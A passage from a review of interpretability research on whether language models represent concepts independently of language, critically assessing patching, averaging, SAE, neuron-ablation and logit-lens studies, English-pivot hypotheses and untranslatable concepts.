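| 17–31 | "libro", Italian for "book" |

Up to layer 11, the copied vector makes no difference, so it contains nothing yet about this particular translation. Between layers 12 and 16, it contains the instruction to answer in Italian, but the model still takes the word from the French–Chinese prompt. From about layer 17, the vector contains the word too. The middle stage is less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that these models determine the language and the word in overlapping layers.

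The output language can change while the word stays the same, but this doesn't yet show that the model represents the word independently of language. Dumas and colleagues describe two possibilities. The model might have one representation of a book, whatever language the word came from, and a separate step for each output language that turns it into a word. Or it might have a German representation for "Buch" and a French one for "livre", and a separate routine for translating each language into each of the others. For ten languages, the first arrangement needs ten output steps, while the second needs 90 routines.

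In another experiment, the researchers patched the word itself instead of the final quotation mark. They replaced the vectors at the French word for "lemon" with those at "Buch", from a chosen layer through the last. When the patch started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". Patches that started later did not work because the final token had already received its information about the word.

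A vector that the model computed from a German word in a prompt asking for Italian can therefore produce the right Chinese word in a prompt about French. Both arrangements allow this result, because the second would only need a German–Chinese routine that works even when the prompt is labelled as French.

### Averaging one concept over several languages

To decide between the two, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept over several languages. If concept and language are separate, the vector for concept C in language ℓ might be a simple sum:

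z(C, ℓ) = z_C + z_ℓ

The average over k languages is then

(1/k) Σᵢ z(C, ℓᵢ) = z_C + (1/k) Σᵢ z_ℓᵢ

Averaging leaves the concept part unchanged because it is the same in every term. The language parts average to something that matches no real language, but this should do little harm, since the model gets the output language from the rest of the prompt. If concept and language are instead entangled, there is no common term z_C. Dumas and colleagues expected the average in that case to be an incoherent mixture that would work poorly as input to the routines for particular language pairs.

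The researchers averaged the vectors for each concept over five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages, and inserted the result into the French–Chinese prompt. The probability of the right Chinese word rose above the level they had obtained with the German word alone. They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model designed to be multilingual. They compare the average to a majority vote, in which each language contributes a slightly noisy version of the same concept.

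A control experiment supports part of this explanation. Averaging over five German–Italian prompts with different example words did not improve the translation, so the benefit must come from using several languages, not just from averaging several vectors.

The model could also define a concept from an averaged vector. Dumas and colleagues wrote prompts that pair words with short definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and replaced the vector of the last word with an average. They scored the resulting definition by its similarity to BabelNet's definitions, using a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences. Llama 2 7B's definitions scored about as well as, or better than, those it wrote when given the word itself. Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same trend. This test goes beyond matching one word with another because the model must produce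 a whole phrase about the concept. However, a definition that is merely on the right topic could also score well.

### Other explanations for the improvement

In the main experiment, Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages. A fifth of the average for "book" therefore came from the Chinese word the model was supposed to produce, and the model might have copied it. The appendix repeats the experiment in other languages, but neither the text nor the caption lists the languages in each average, so the repetition doesn't rule out copying.

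The definition test does more to rule out copying, which can't explain the success of averages that leave out the output language. For definitions in English, none of the averages included English. For definitions in French, one average combined Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish words. Another came from prompts to translate into those four languages, but the source word was always English, so it was hardly an average over languages. For definitions in Chinese, one of the two averages used only Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean words.

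It might still explain some of the improvement in translation. Dumas and colleagues compared the average with a German word, not with each of the five languages separately. If the Chinese word alone did better than the average, the majority vote would be the wrong explanation. Reporting the result for each language would be an easy way to check this.

A model may be able to read an average of entangled codes after all. Suppose that five languages encode "book" along five unrelated directions, each with a vector of length 1, and that the model has a separate reader for each language. In the average, each code has a fifth of its usual strength. But all five readers add support to the same Chinese word, so their combined support is 5 × 1/5 = 1, as much as one language would provide at full strength. Llama models also rescale vectors to a standard size before each block reads them. The average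 of five unrelated directions has a length of 1/√5, or about 0.45, so rescaling it to length 1 raises each code's strength from 0.2 to 0.45 and the combined support to 2.2. In this simplified case, averaging entangled codes would improve the translation.

Real models are more complicated, and weakened codes might fail to activate later neurons. Still, the example shows that the improvement isn't decisive. The interference predicted by Dumas and colleagues would occur if the French–Chinese prompt activated only a routine for French. But their experiment with "Buch" had already shown that the model can use a German vector in that prompt.

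A common representation is more plausible because a separate reader for every pair of languages would be wasteful, but a removal test would give more direct evidence. Researchers could find the directions that distinguish "book" from "lemon" in German and delete them from the vectors of Spanish words. Translation of the Spanish words should then fail if the two languages share a representation, and still work if they don't.

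The choice of words also limits the conclusion. Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from a list of 200 basic English words for things one can picture. Such words tend to have close equivalents in other languages, and many will have appeared in bilingual word lists in a model's training data. The researchers acknowledge that results might differ for more complex concepts and for those specific to a language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

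### Repeating the test through a model's training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoid several of these problems in *When Meanings Meet*. They applied the averaging method to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They used 398 nouns, including abstract ones such as "triumph", and checked the whole word the model produced. Dumas and colleagues checked only the first token, which could count "organizer" as a correct answer for "organ".

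The averages also excluded English and both languages of the prompt receiving the patch. For a French–English prompt, the average covered all 42 ordered pairs of Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. Cantonese stayed in the average when the output was Chinese, and the two languages share many written words, so the results for English and Russian output are the cleanest.

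For most language pairs, even early in training, the model produced the intended word at least as often with the patch as it did when translating normally. If models first learned separate representations and later merged them, we might expect patches from English to work earlier in training than multilingual averages. Körner and colleagues tested this with vectors from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. When the output was English, these patches initially worked better than the multilingual averages, but not by much. When the output was Chinese or Russian, the averages did as well or better.

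The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens of text, so the study could have missed an earlier stage. The researchers also ran shorter tests on two larger models. In Apertus 8B, which was trained on 1,811 languages, patching already worked at the first available checkpoint. It also worked in OLMo-2 7B, whose training text was meant to be English, though less well than in the multilingual models. Patching in OLMo-2 7B worked better as training went on.

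Körner and colleagues also asked native speakers to classify the model's answers, and found that some of the apparent improvement had little to do with better translation. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, EuroLLM could translate it as "avocado" where the dataset expected "attorney". The averaged patch contained no French, so it lacked this ambiguity, and the model answered "attorney". The model also copied French "tour" into English unchanged without the patch, but produced "tower" with it.

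This suggests another reason for the improvement that Dumas and colleagues observed. German "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock. Averaging over more German prompts doesn't remove that ambiguity, but adding Spanish and Russian words does, because their ambiguities are different. Both this explanation and theirs predict the same result for the control that averaged within a single language pair. The model still has to combine information across languages to choose the sense they share, so this explanation isn't purely superficial. But it doesn't require the average to be a purer version of a concept the model already had.

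The gains also depend on how poorly the model translates without a patch. EuroLLM could hardly translate from Swahili, which was not among its training languages, so a patch helped by replacing a word it couldn't translate. When the output was Russian or Chinese, patches never did better than ordinary translation from English. For the rarest words, patching worsened translations from French and Spanish into English.

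The model's mistakes may be the most informative part of the study. Near misses, such as the more general "drink" for "liquor" or the related "dress" for "skirt", were more common than completely wrong answers. A memorised table of translations would probably give either the right word or an unrelated one. The near misses suggest that the averaged vector lies in a space organised by meaning, even where it doesn't identify a single word.

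In the last tenth of training, exact matches became more frequent while the number of synonyms stayed about the same. Körner and colleagues attribute this to a switch from translations aligned mostly with English to translations that align many languages with one another. They may be right, but EuroLLM's developers also raised the share of high-quality text, such as Wikipedia articles and books, from 9% to 34% at the same point, so the study can't separate the two effects.

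### From words to sentences

Patching has also worked on longer texts, although what the patch transfers is less clear. *Language Defaults Before Content* selected reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 3 4B answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying the vector at the last token in layer 17 from the successful run into the failing one raised accuracy to 71%. With a vector from a different question, accuracy was 26%, about chance for four options. Patching one layer earlier also had little effect.

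The control shows that the vector carries information about the particular question. But the questions are multiple-choice, and the patched token comes right before the answer, so the vector may contain little more than "the answer is C", which is the same in every language, and not the meaning of the passage.

The translation results avoid that problem but are much weaker. The researchers chose sentences that the model translated into English well from one language, such as Hindi, but badly from another, such as Kashmiri. Patching a single vector from the good run into the bad one at layer 17 raised the score by 1.8 points on chrF++, a 100-point measure of how closely the wording matches a reference translation. Patching from a different sentence lowered it by 2.4 points. We shouldn't expect one vector to carry a whole sentence, and the patch may have mostly supplied a better first word.

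These experiments also complicate Dumas and colleagues' finding that the model determines the output language before the concept. When the choice was between related output languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, patches affected the language only at around layer 24, well after the layers where they affected the content. The order seems to depend on the task and on the candidate languages.

### Isolating the part that languages share

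All of these patches replace whole vectors, so they don't show which part of a vector carries the concept. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to isolate that part by averaging SAE features. They took their material from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a subject, here conference organisation. Different ontologies define many of the same things, such as "author" or "paper", and experts have recorded 174 of these matches.

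O'Reilly and colleagues turned each definition into a short English text, machine-translated it into French and Chinese, and ran all the versions through Gemma 2 2B. They kept only the SAE features that were active on both the English text and one of its translations, and averaged their activations. Then they tested whether these averages were more similar for pairs of definitions that experts had matched than for unmatched pairs. With short texts, the correlation between similarity and the experts' matches rose from 0.09 for English alone to 0.39 with French and 0.33 with Chinese. With longer texts, it rose from 0.18 to 0.20 with French and 0.35 with Chinese.

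The researchers interpret this as evidence that averaging removes information about language and leaves a purer representation of meaning. Their example is hard to reconcile with this interpretation. For "author", three features remained after averaging with Chinese, but none looks related to authorship. Their automatic labels mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". Such labels can be wrong, and one of these features is in the model's first layer, where features usually respond to particular tokens.

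Removing features could also have raised the correlation by itself, for instance by eliminating those that are active on almost any English text. Comparing two English paraphrases, or dropping the same number of features at random, would show how much the second language contributes. O'Reilly and colleagues also didn't insert the averages back into the model, so their result tests whether the averages are useful for matching definitions, not whether Gemma uses them.

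### Disabling neurons that every language needs

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, did intervene, and drew a much bolder conclusion. They studied 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They define a "neuron" as a single row or column of a model's parameters. A neuron is related to a language if switching it off noticeably changes the model's internal output on every text they tested in that language. Neurons related to all six languages are "shared". All the others are "exclusive", including any related to five of the six.

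The shared and exclusive neurons each made up roughly 0.3% of a model. The researchers disabled each group and measured the rise in perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text. They then compared the damage per neuron:

importance = (ΔPPL_shared / N_shared) / (ΔPPL_exclusive / N_exclusive)

ΔPPL is the rise in perplexity after disabling a group, and N is the number of neurons in it. In older models, such as the first Llama and Qwen 1.5, the two groups were about equally important. In Qwen 2.5, disabling shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage than disabling the other group. Disabling the same number of random neurons did hardly any damage. Chen and colleagues conclude that shared neurons in recent models have become language-agnostic and support abstract thought.

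The experiment shows that these neurons are indispensable, but not that they have anything to do with concepts. A neuron for smallness would hardly matter outside sentences about size, so a procedure that selects only neurons that matter on every text would exclude it. The neurons that pass are more likely to do general work that any text requires, such as keeping activations within a normal range. Disabling them would ruin the model's predictions in every language even if they represented no concepts. Evidence about concepts would have to be more selective. For example, disabling a group of neurons might impair answers about size in all six languages but leave answers about colour intact.

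Chen and colleagues also report that, within a model series, the proportion of shared neurons rises with multilingual ability, with an average correlation of 0.92. But a series such as Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5 at one size has only three data points, and almost everything about the models improved over the same period.

They used their score to predict which neurons would benefit most from further training. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has a medium score, training the shared neurons helped most, raising accuracy on a multilingual mathematics test by 5.7 points, compared with 3.6 for exclusive neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a high score, training exclusive neurons raised accuracy by 4.0 points. These results fit the prediction, but there was only one model at each score level, and the models with higher scores were also larger.

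Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) report a more selective experiment on grammar in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained probes to detect properties such as plural number, past tense and gender in the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, across 23 languages. For each probe, they identified the 32 SAE features that most influenced its decision, and counted a feature as multilingual if it was on this list for at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual features in Llama 3 lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so a small set of features accounts for most of the effect. This resembles the removal test that the averaging experiments lack, but it measures damage to a probe rather than to the model's own output. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also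 steered single features while Llama 3 translated sentences among English, French, German and Turkish. Steering often changed the tense or number of the translation and rarely affected other grammatical properties. However, it sometimes failed or produced nonsense, and it usually required activations well above the natural range. Some features that strongly affected a probe had no similar effect on what the model wrote.

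### Swapping shared features between languages

If a feature means the same thing in two languages, replacing its value in one with its value in the other should not disturb the model. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, using school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They used five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages.

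At each layer, the researchers trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a geometry-invariant one. The second has an additional training objective that favors similar features for solutions to the same problem and different features for solutions to different problems, regardless of the language they are written in. The researchers could therefore make features more similar across languages and test whether this also made them more interchangeable.

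To swap features, they took the vector r from, say, a German solution and computed its feature activations f. Wherever a feature was also active on the French solution to the same problem, they replaced its German value with the French one, which gave a new set of activations f′. They then put this vector back into the model:

r′ = decode(f′) + (r − decode(f))

"Decode" is the second half of the SAE. The term in brackets is the part of the original vector that the SAE did not reconstruct, so only the swapped features change. Bogdanov and Huang measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed at the end of the solution and divided this by the number of swapped features. A low value means the features are interchangeable.

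| Model | Active features shared by two languages, ordinary SAE | Average rise in CKA with the geometry-invariant SAE | Layers where it made swaps less disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

The additional objective made the languages more similar in every model, but it consistently made features more interchangeable only in the two Qwen models. Llama had the largest gain in similarity, but swapping its features became more disruptive at most layers. In Gemma, swapping features became more disruptive at every layer.

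With the ordinary SAE on Gemma, around 90% of active features were common to both languages, yet swapping their values changed the model's most likely next token about a third of the time. Evidently, two texts can activate nearly the same features but at different values, and those differences can affect the model's predictions. Measures that only count active features, such as Jaccard similarity, miss this.

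There is reason to doubt Gemma's 90%, however. It corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8, higher than the 0.73 that Karne found between two spellings of the same Serbian sentence in a larger Gemma 3 model. Bogdanov and Huang trained their SAEs on standardised activations, in which every entry has the same average and spread, but used raw activations for the main swapping experiment. An SAE that receives unusually large values in a few entries might activate the same features for almost any text. That would fit the result of one control, in which swapping in values from a different mathematics problem disrupted Gemma slightly less than swapping in values from the same problem. The shared features therefore seem to have carried little information about which problem it was.

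The researchers repeated the swaps with standardised activations at six layers of the other models. The Qwen results held, but the results reversed at three of the four Llama and Phi layers. The geometry-invariant SAE did better at four of the six layers with raw activations and at five with standardised ones. Support for the general finding that greater similarity doesn't guarantee interchangeability therefore comes mainly from the raw activations, and the results for individual Llama and Phi layers are unreliable.

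It is also unclear what the interchangeable features represent. Bogdanov and Huang found that the most consistently shared features, each active in at least four of the six languages, mostly mark the structure of a solution. Some respond to the full stop after the final answer, and others to the verb that introduces it, such as English "is", German "ist" or Spanish "es". None of the examples represents an arithmetical operation. With the geometry-invariant SAE, values from the same problem were less disruptive than values from a different one in all seven comparisons, so the features must carry some information about the problem. That information could be just the answer, which all six languages write with the same digits. Swapping values between different problems that have the same answer would show whether the features carry anything more.

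## Checking whether the common representation is English

A model could find the opposite of "petit" by translating it into "small", working out that the opposite is "large", and translating that into "grand". Its languages would then share a representation, but it would be English rather than an abstract concept. Researchers call a language used this way a pivot language. English is the most likely pivot because most models learn mainly from English text.

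The patching experiments don't rule out the possibility that the common representation is English. Körner and colleagues left English out of their averages and the model still translated well, but it might have converted the Spanish and Polish words into English internally before they averaged the vectors. Settling the question requires evidence about what the middle layers encode.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

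To score the tokens in its vocabulary, a model compares the vector from its last layer with a stored vector for each token. It then converts the scores, called logits, into probabilities. The vectors in all layers have the same number of entries, so a researcher can apply this last step earlier. The method is called the logit lens, and the blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020:

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

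Here h is the vector from a middle layer, norm rescales it to a standard size, and U contains the stored token vectors, one per row. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so p shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" ("flower"), and the model had to answer "花". Other prompts asked the model to repeat a word or to fill a gap in a sentence. The researchers chose 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English equivalents, so they could read off the probability of both versions at every layer.

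The translation prompts contained no English, but English words appeared in the middle of the model anyway. These are the stages in the largest version, which has 80 layers:

| Layers | Prediction according to the logit lens |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | Almost any token, with nearly equal probabilities |
| 41–70 | Mostly the English word, such as "flower" |
| 71–80 | Mostly the Chinese word, such as "花" |

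The smaller versions went through the same stages. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English, but English still came first with German, French and Russian words.

### English words or concepts close to them

Wendler and colleagues think it is too simple to say that Llama 2 translates into English and back, because most of a middle-layer vector has little to do with predicting the next token. They measured how closely a vector lines up with the stored token vectors, relative to how closely those line up with one another. The figure was about 20% in the layers where English dominated and rose to 30% as the model switched to Chinese. If the earlier vectors had been ready to produce "flower", their figure should have been closer to the later one.

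They propose instead that the middle layers form a concept space. The vector for a flower lies near all the tokens that could express it, and "flower" is the nearest because the model was trained on so much English. On this account, the common representation consists of concepts that are biased towards English.

The lens can exaggerate such a bias because softmax turns modest differences in score into large differences in probability. Suppose a vector gives "flower" a score of 12, "花" a score of 10, and every other token a negligible score. Softmax converts the first two scores into probabilities of about 88% and 12%, so the lens would show an overwhelmingly English state even though the two words have similar scores.

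The bias that Wendler and colleagues measured concerns distance from English words. A concept could lie close to an English word and still have boundaries that owe nothing to English. It therefore helps to distinguish three hypotheses about what a model's middle layers contain:

- English words, which the model translates back at the end (translation into English)
- concepts that no language has shaped more than another (neutral concepts)
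- concepts, not words, but ones that divide up the world as English does (concepts shaped by English)

Each pair of hypotheses predicts a different result in some experiment.

| Hypotheses | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Translation into English or neutral concepts | Remove the direction for the English word while the model translates from French to Chinese. Translation should fail if the model needs the English word. If concepts are neutral, it should suffer no more than after removing the German word's direction. |
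| Translation into English or concepts shaped by English | Translate French "chauve-souris", the animal, into Chinese. Answers that mean a baseball bat would suggest that the model went through the word "bat". English speakers have two concepts here, so concepts shaped by English would not cause this mistake. |
| Neutral concepts or concepts shaped by English | Compare Hindi "tau" (father's elder brother) with "chacha" (father's younger brother). If English shaped the concepts, the middle layers should separate these two less well than they separate equally common words that English also distinguishes. |

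### English in longer texts

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, divided the possibilities differently, asking whether models work in a space that is centred on English, language-agnostic, or specific to the input language. They argue for the first, which covers both translation into English and concepts shaped by English.

The researchers had four open models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each word, they checked whether its English equivalent appeared among the tokens that the logit lens decoded. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared inside the model before it wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". English equivalents mostly did not appear before grammatical words such as "du" and "le". In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69%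 in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

The gap between nouns and grammatical words is evidence against the simplest form of translation, in which the model first composes an English sentence. Such a model would need "of the" as much as "lake". The result fits better with a model that selects content in a space near English nouns and verbs and works out the grammar in the output language.

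Schut and colleagues then steered the models towards topics such as animals. They found the direction for a topic by comparing sentences in one language, added it while the model wrote in another, and counted a success if the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. Directions from English sentences worked better than those from the output language. They argue that the source language should make little difference if the space were universal.

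That inference is weaker than it looks, because these models were trained on far more English than Dutch. They may therefore encode an English sentence about animals more accurately, even if the space they encode it in is language-neutral. The directions from different languages were also broadly similar, and part of the difference between them came from the language of the sentences. This suggests a common component for the topic, which the English sentences may have captured best.

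### Models with less English in their training

If the English stage comes from the training text, it should change when that text changes. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) tested this with Japanese. Llama went through English when producing Japanese. Swallow, which was further trained on Japanese, gave Japanese words noticeable probability in its middle layers. In LLM-jp, which was trained on both English and Japanese, English was nearly absent from the middle layers when the model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences.

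The kind of multilingual training text also seems to matter. *OpenSeal* (2026) compared a model trained only on parallel sentences with one trained on a multilingual mixture. Both went through an English stage on Chinese gap-filling prompts, but the model trained on parallel sentences assigned more probability to English, especially in the last layers. Training on translations may therefore strengthen a model's tie to English, even though it teaches the model which sentences have the same meaning.

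Languages can share features in a model trained without English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again near the output, whatever the proportion of English. A model trained without English, on equal amounts of the other four languages, showed the same pattern, with the average score peaking in layers 5 and 6.

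Harrasse and colleagues call the sharing an architectural property. Their four-layer models did not show the rise and fall, so depth appears to matter too. They also use "pivot language" for the shared representation, which need not be a language. The experiment shows that a model can develop shared features without English, but the shared features of a model trained mostly on English could still be shaped around it.

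### What the logit lens leaves open

The logit lens can only output vocabulary items. The vocabulary has no item for the concept of a flower independent of any language, so if a middle layer represented exactly that concept, the lens would still output whichever token scored highest. That token could be English under all three hypotheses. The lens also misses any information that doesn't affect the scores, including much of what later layers will use.

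The lens can also be unreliable because it assumes that middle layers use the same directions as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that directions can drift from layer to layer, and that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens corrects for this drift by learning a separate conversion for each layer that makes its vectors resemble the last layer's. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final answer, so it could learn to convert an English state into "花" and hide the English they were looking for.

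*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared both lenses with a method that ignores the vocabulary, using the same activations. This method collects a layer's vectors for texts in each candidate language, fits a normal (bell-shaped) distribution to each language's vectors, and calculates which distribution a new vector most probably belongs to.

On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the clouds did. The two methods disagreed most on moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, where the lens still indicated English in layers that the clouds assigned to the language of the question. They agreed more closely on Apertus, a more multilingual model in which both found little English. When an Apertus vector fell into the wrong cloud, the cloud nearly always belonged to another non-English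 language. On word translation, where the right answers were known, the lens also found less English in Aya 23 than in Llama 2, and even less in Apertus.

The clouds are no more decisive than the lens. A French question will leave traces of French in the model's vectors, and these could place a vector in the French cloud even if the model had put the content into English. The lens is instead sensitive to the language the model could output. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that neither method reveals a single internal lingua franca, and that there is no ground truth for judging which is more accurate.

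*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) also used the lens, tracking how highly each layer ranked the correct answer to mathematics problems. The rankings developed in much the same way in every language, and widely used languages resembled English most. The paper interprets this as convergence on an English-centred pathway, but similarity is symmetric, so a resemblance between French and English doesn't show which of them is the centre. If French and German were each closer to English than to one another, that would be evidence for an English centre.

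### Evidence from interventions

*Language Defaults Before Content* offers a different explanation for English in the middle layers. In some of its patching experiments, the successful run translated into English and the failing run into another language. The patches in these experiments made Gemma 3 4B switch to English at around layers 15 and 16, just before the content starts to matter at layer 17. They worked equally well when the vector came from an unrelated sentence or was an average over many sentences.

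If English appeared because the model was translating the sentence, it should appear together with the content. Instead, it appears before the content and independently of it, which looks more like a setting for the output language. That would fit Lindsey and colleagues' view that English is Claude 3.5 Haiku's default output. However, the successful prompts in these cases asked for English, so the patch alone can't show whether English is a default or just the language requested.

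English representations can also correct mistakes in other languages. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, such as French. Copying middle-layer activations from the English run into the French one often corrected the answer. Activations from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter did so less often, so the copied activations carried more than the letter. In a separate comparison, questions that a model got right in both languages had more similar representations across the two languages than those it got right only in English.

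This shows that the French run can use an English representation, and that some runs fail because they don't reach a similar one. It doesn't show that successful French runs pass through English. A patch from a correct Spanish run might work as well, which would mean the failed run lacked the content, not its English form.

Behavioural evidence also counts against a strict English pivot. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. A model that already translated everything into English should lose little when given the question in English. The paper describes the models as "locally monolingual", meaning that they process a question in its own language. Translation errors could explain part of the difference, though.

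This evidence makes word-for-word translation into English the least likely hypothesis. It is harder to tell whether the concepts are neutral or shaped by English, because nearly all the tests so far use words that have equivalents in every language tested, and the two hypotheses make almost the same predictions for such words. The answer probably differs between Llama 2 and a model like Apertus.

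### Concepts without an equivalent

The translation experiments of Dumas and colleagues left out words like "Waldeinsamkeit", which combines solitude in the woods with a feeling of connection to nature. Their method could not test such a word without changes, because a word with no equivalent in Spanish or Chinese has no translations to average over and no correct answer to check against. The logit lens would have the same problem, since it might show "forest" or "lonely", and we could not tell from either whether the model has the whole concept or only its parts.

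Their definition task is more promising. A researcher could copy the vector for "Waldeinsamkeit" into an English prompt that asks for a definition. If the model described both the solitude and the connection to nature, the middle layers would contain a concept that English has no word for. That would be evidence against translation into single English words. It would not rule out concepts shaped by English, because English speakers can understand the definition too.

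Words with no single-word equivalent in another language tend to match that language's words less closely in models' representations. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, studied Korean and English emotion words in models trained only on those two languages. They put each word into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, and measured how similar its vector was to that of the closest word in the other language. They repeated this with 4,000 combinations of model, layer, mathematical transformation and training sample for each direction of translation. Words with no single-word equivalent had weaker matches on average than other words in 94% of the combinations from Korean to English and 97% from English to Korean.

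A classifier based on this measure ranked a random untranslatable word as less translatable than a random ordinary one 81% of the time in Korean and 76% of the time in English. It found 18 of the 19 untranslatable Korean words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but at that threshold it would also flag many ordinary words. Untranslatable words may be rarer, and models may represent rare words less precisely. Matching the two groups for frequency would separate the effect of rarity from a difference in meaning. If the result holds, these models don't simply map every Korean emotion to the nearest English one.

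### Concepts that resist alignment

In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue that some concepts cannot be translated faithfully, even in principle. Their examples include honorifics and the Mandarin phrase "xīnkǔ le", which acknowledges someone's hard work. Its force depends on who is speaking to whom and whether the speaker owes the other person something, so "good job" may fit one situation and sound condescending in another.

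They represent a concept as a cloud of vectors, one for each use of the expression. A faithful mapping from the Mandarin cloud to the English one must send the centre of one close to the centre of the other and preserve which uses are near neighbours. If no mapping does both within a chosen tolerance, the concepts are unalignable. Comparing average vectors tests only whether the centres match, so it could rate "xīnkǔ le" and "good job" as equivalent despite their differences in use.

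The definition depends heavily on which mappings it allows. Shifting the Mandarin cloud until its centre matches the English one would meet both conditions perfectly, because a shift changes no distances. The definition is only useful if every Mandarin use must map to an actual English use. Whether a concept counts as unalignable would then depend on the collection of English sentences as well as on the model, and a small collection could make an ordinary concept look unalignable.

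Hsieh and Lian also predict that such concepts leave a mark inside models, which they call the representation–intervention gap:

gap = decodability − effect of intervening

Both terms range from 0 to 1. A large gap means researchers can read a structure from the activations but cannot change the model's behaviour by altering it.

Their case study concerns Yami, an endangered language from an island off Taiwan. In nine multilingual models, the three languages that produced activity most similar to Yami's were all Austronesian, like Yami. Hsieh and Lian then fine-tuned the models to translate Yami. Within the MLP blocks, they changed only neurons associated with particular languages, which they had selected with the same kind of entropy score that Verma and colleagues used. In the cleanest comparison, this worked only slightly better than changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.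 The difference was 0.29 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, with an uncertainty range from −0.82 to 1.24.

The study shows that a visible pattern need not help with an intervention, but it provides little evidence about untranslatable concepts, because it tested neurons associated with whole languages rather than with expressions like "xīnkǔ le". Similarity to Yami also correlated strongly with how much text exists in each language (r = 0.88), so the models may have grouped languages by how rare they are. Hsieh and Lian call the study a first test of their hypothesis, not a confirmation. A direct test would decode who is thanking whom from the vector at "xīnkǔ le", change that information, and check whether the English translation changes accordingly.

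### Questions that should have different answers

Bringing a model's representations of different languages closer together can also do harm. The model should give the same percentage of water in the body in every language, but its answer to "What is the emergency number?" should vary if the language suggests where the user lives. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, call the loss of such local answers cultural erasure.

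One study applied four methods of aligning languages to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One of the methods trains the model to give translations similar vectors in a middle layer, and another trains it to prefer answers in the language of the question. On questions with universal answers, these two raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 and 1.9 points, respectively. All four methods lowered accuracy on questions about local customs, and training the model to prefer answers in the question's language lowered it the most, by 3.4 points.

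"Erasure" may be too strong a word. The researchers had removed phrases such as "in Greece" from the questions, so the model had to guess the country from the language. An aligned model might know Greek customs as well as before but no longer assume that a question in Greek is about Greece. Restoring the phrases would show whether the model had lost the knowledge or only the assumption. The guess is also debatable, since the test expected questions in Spanish to be answered for Spain, which most Spanish speakers would find wrong.

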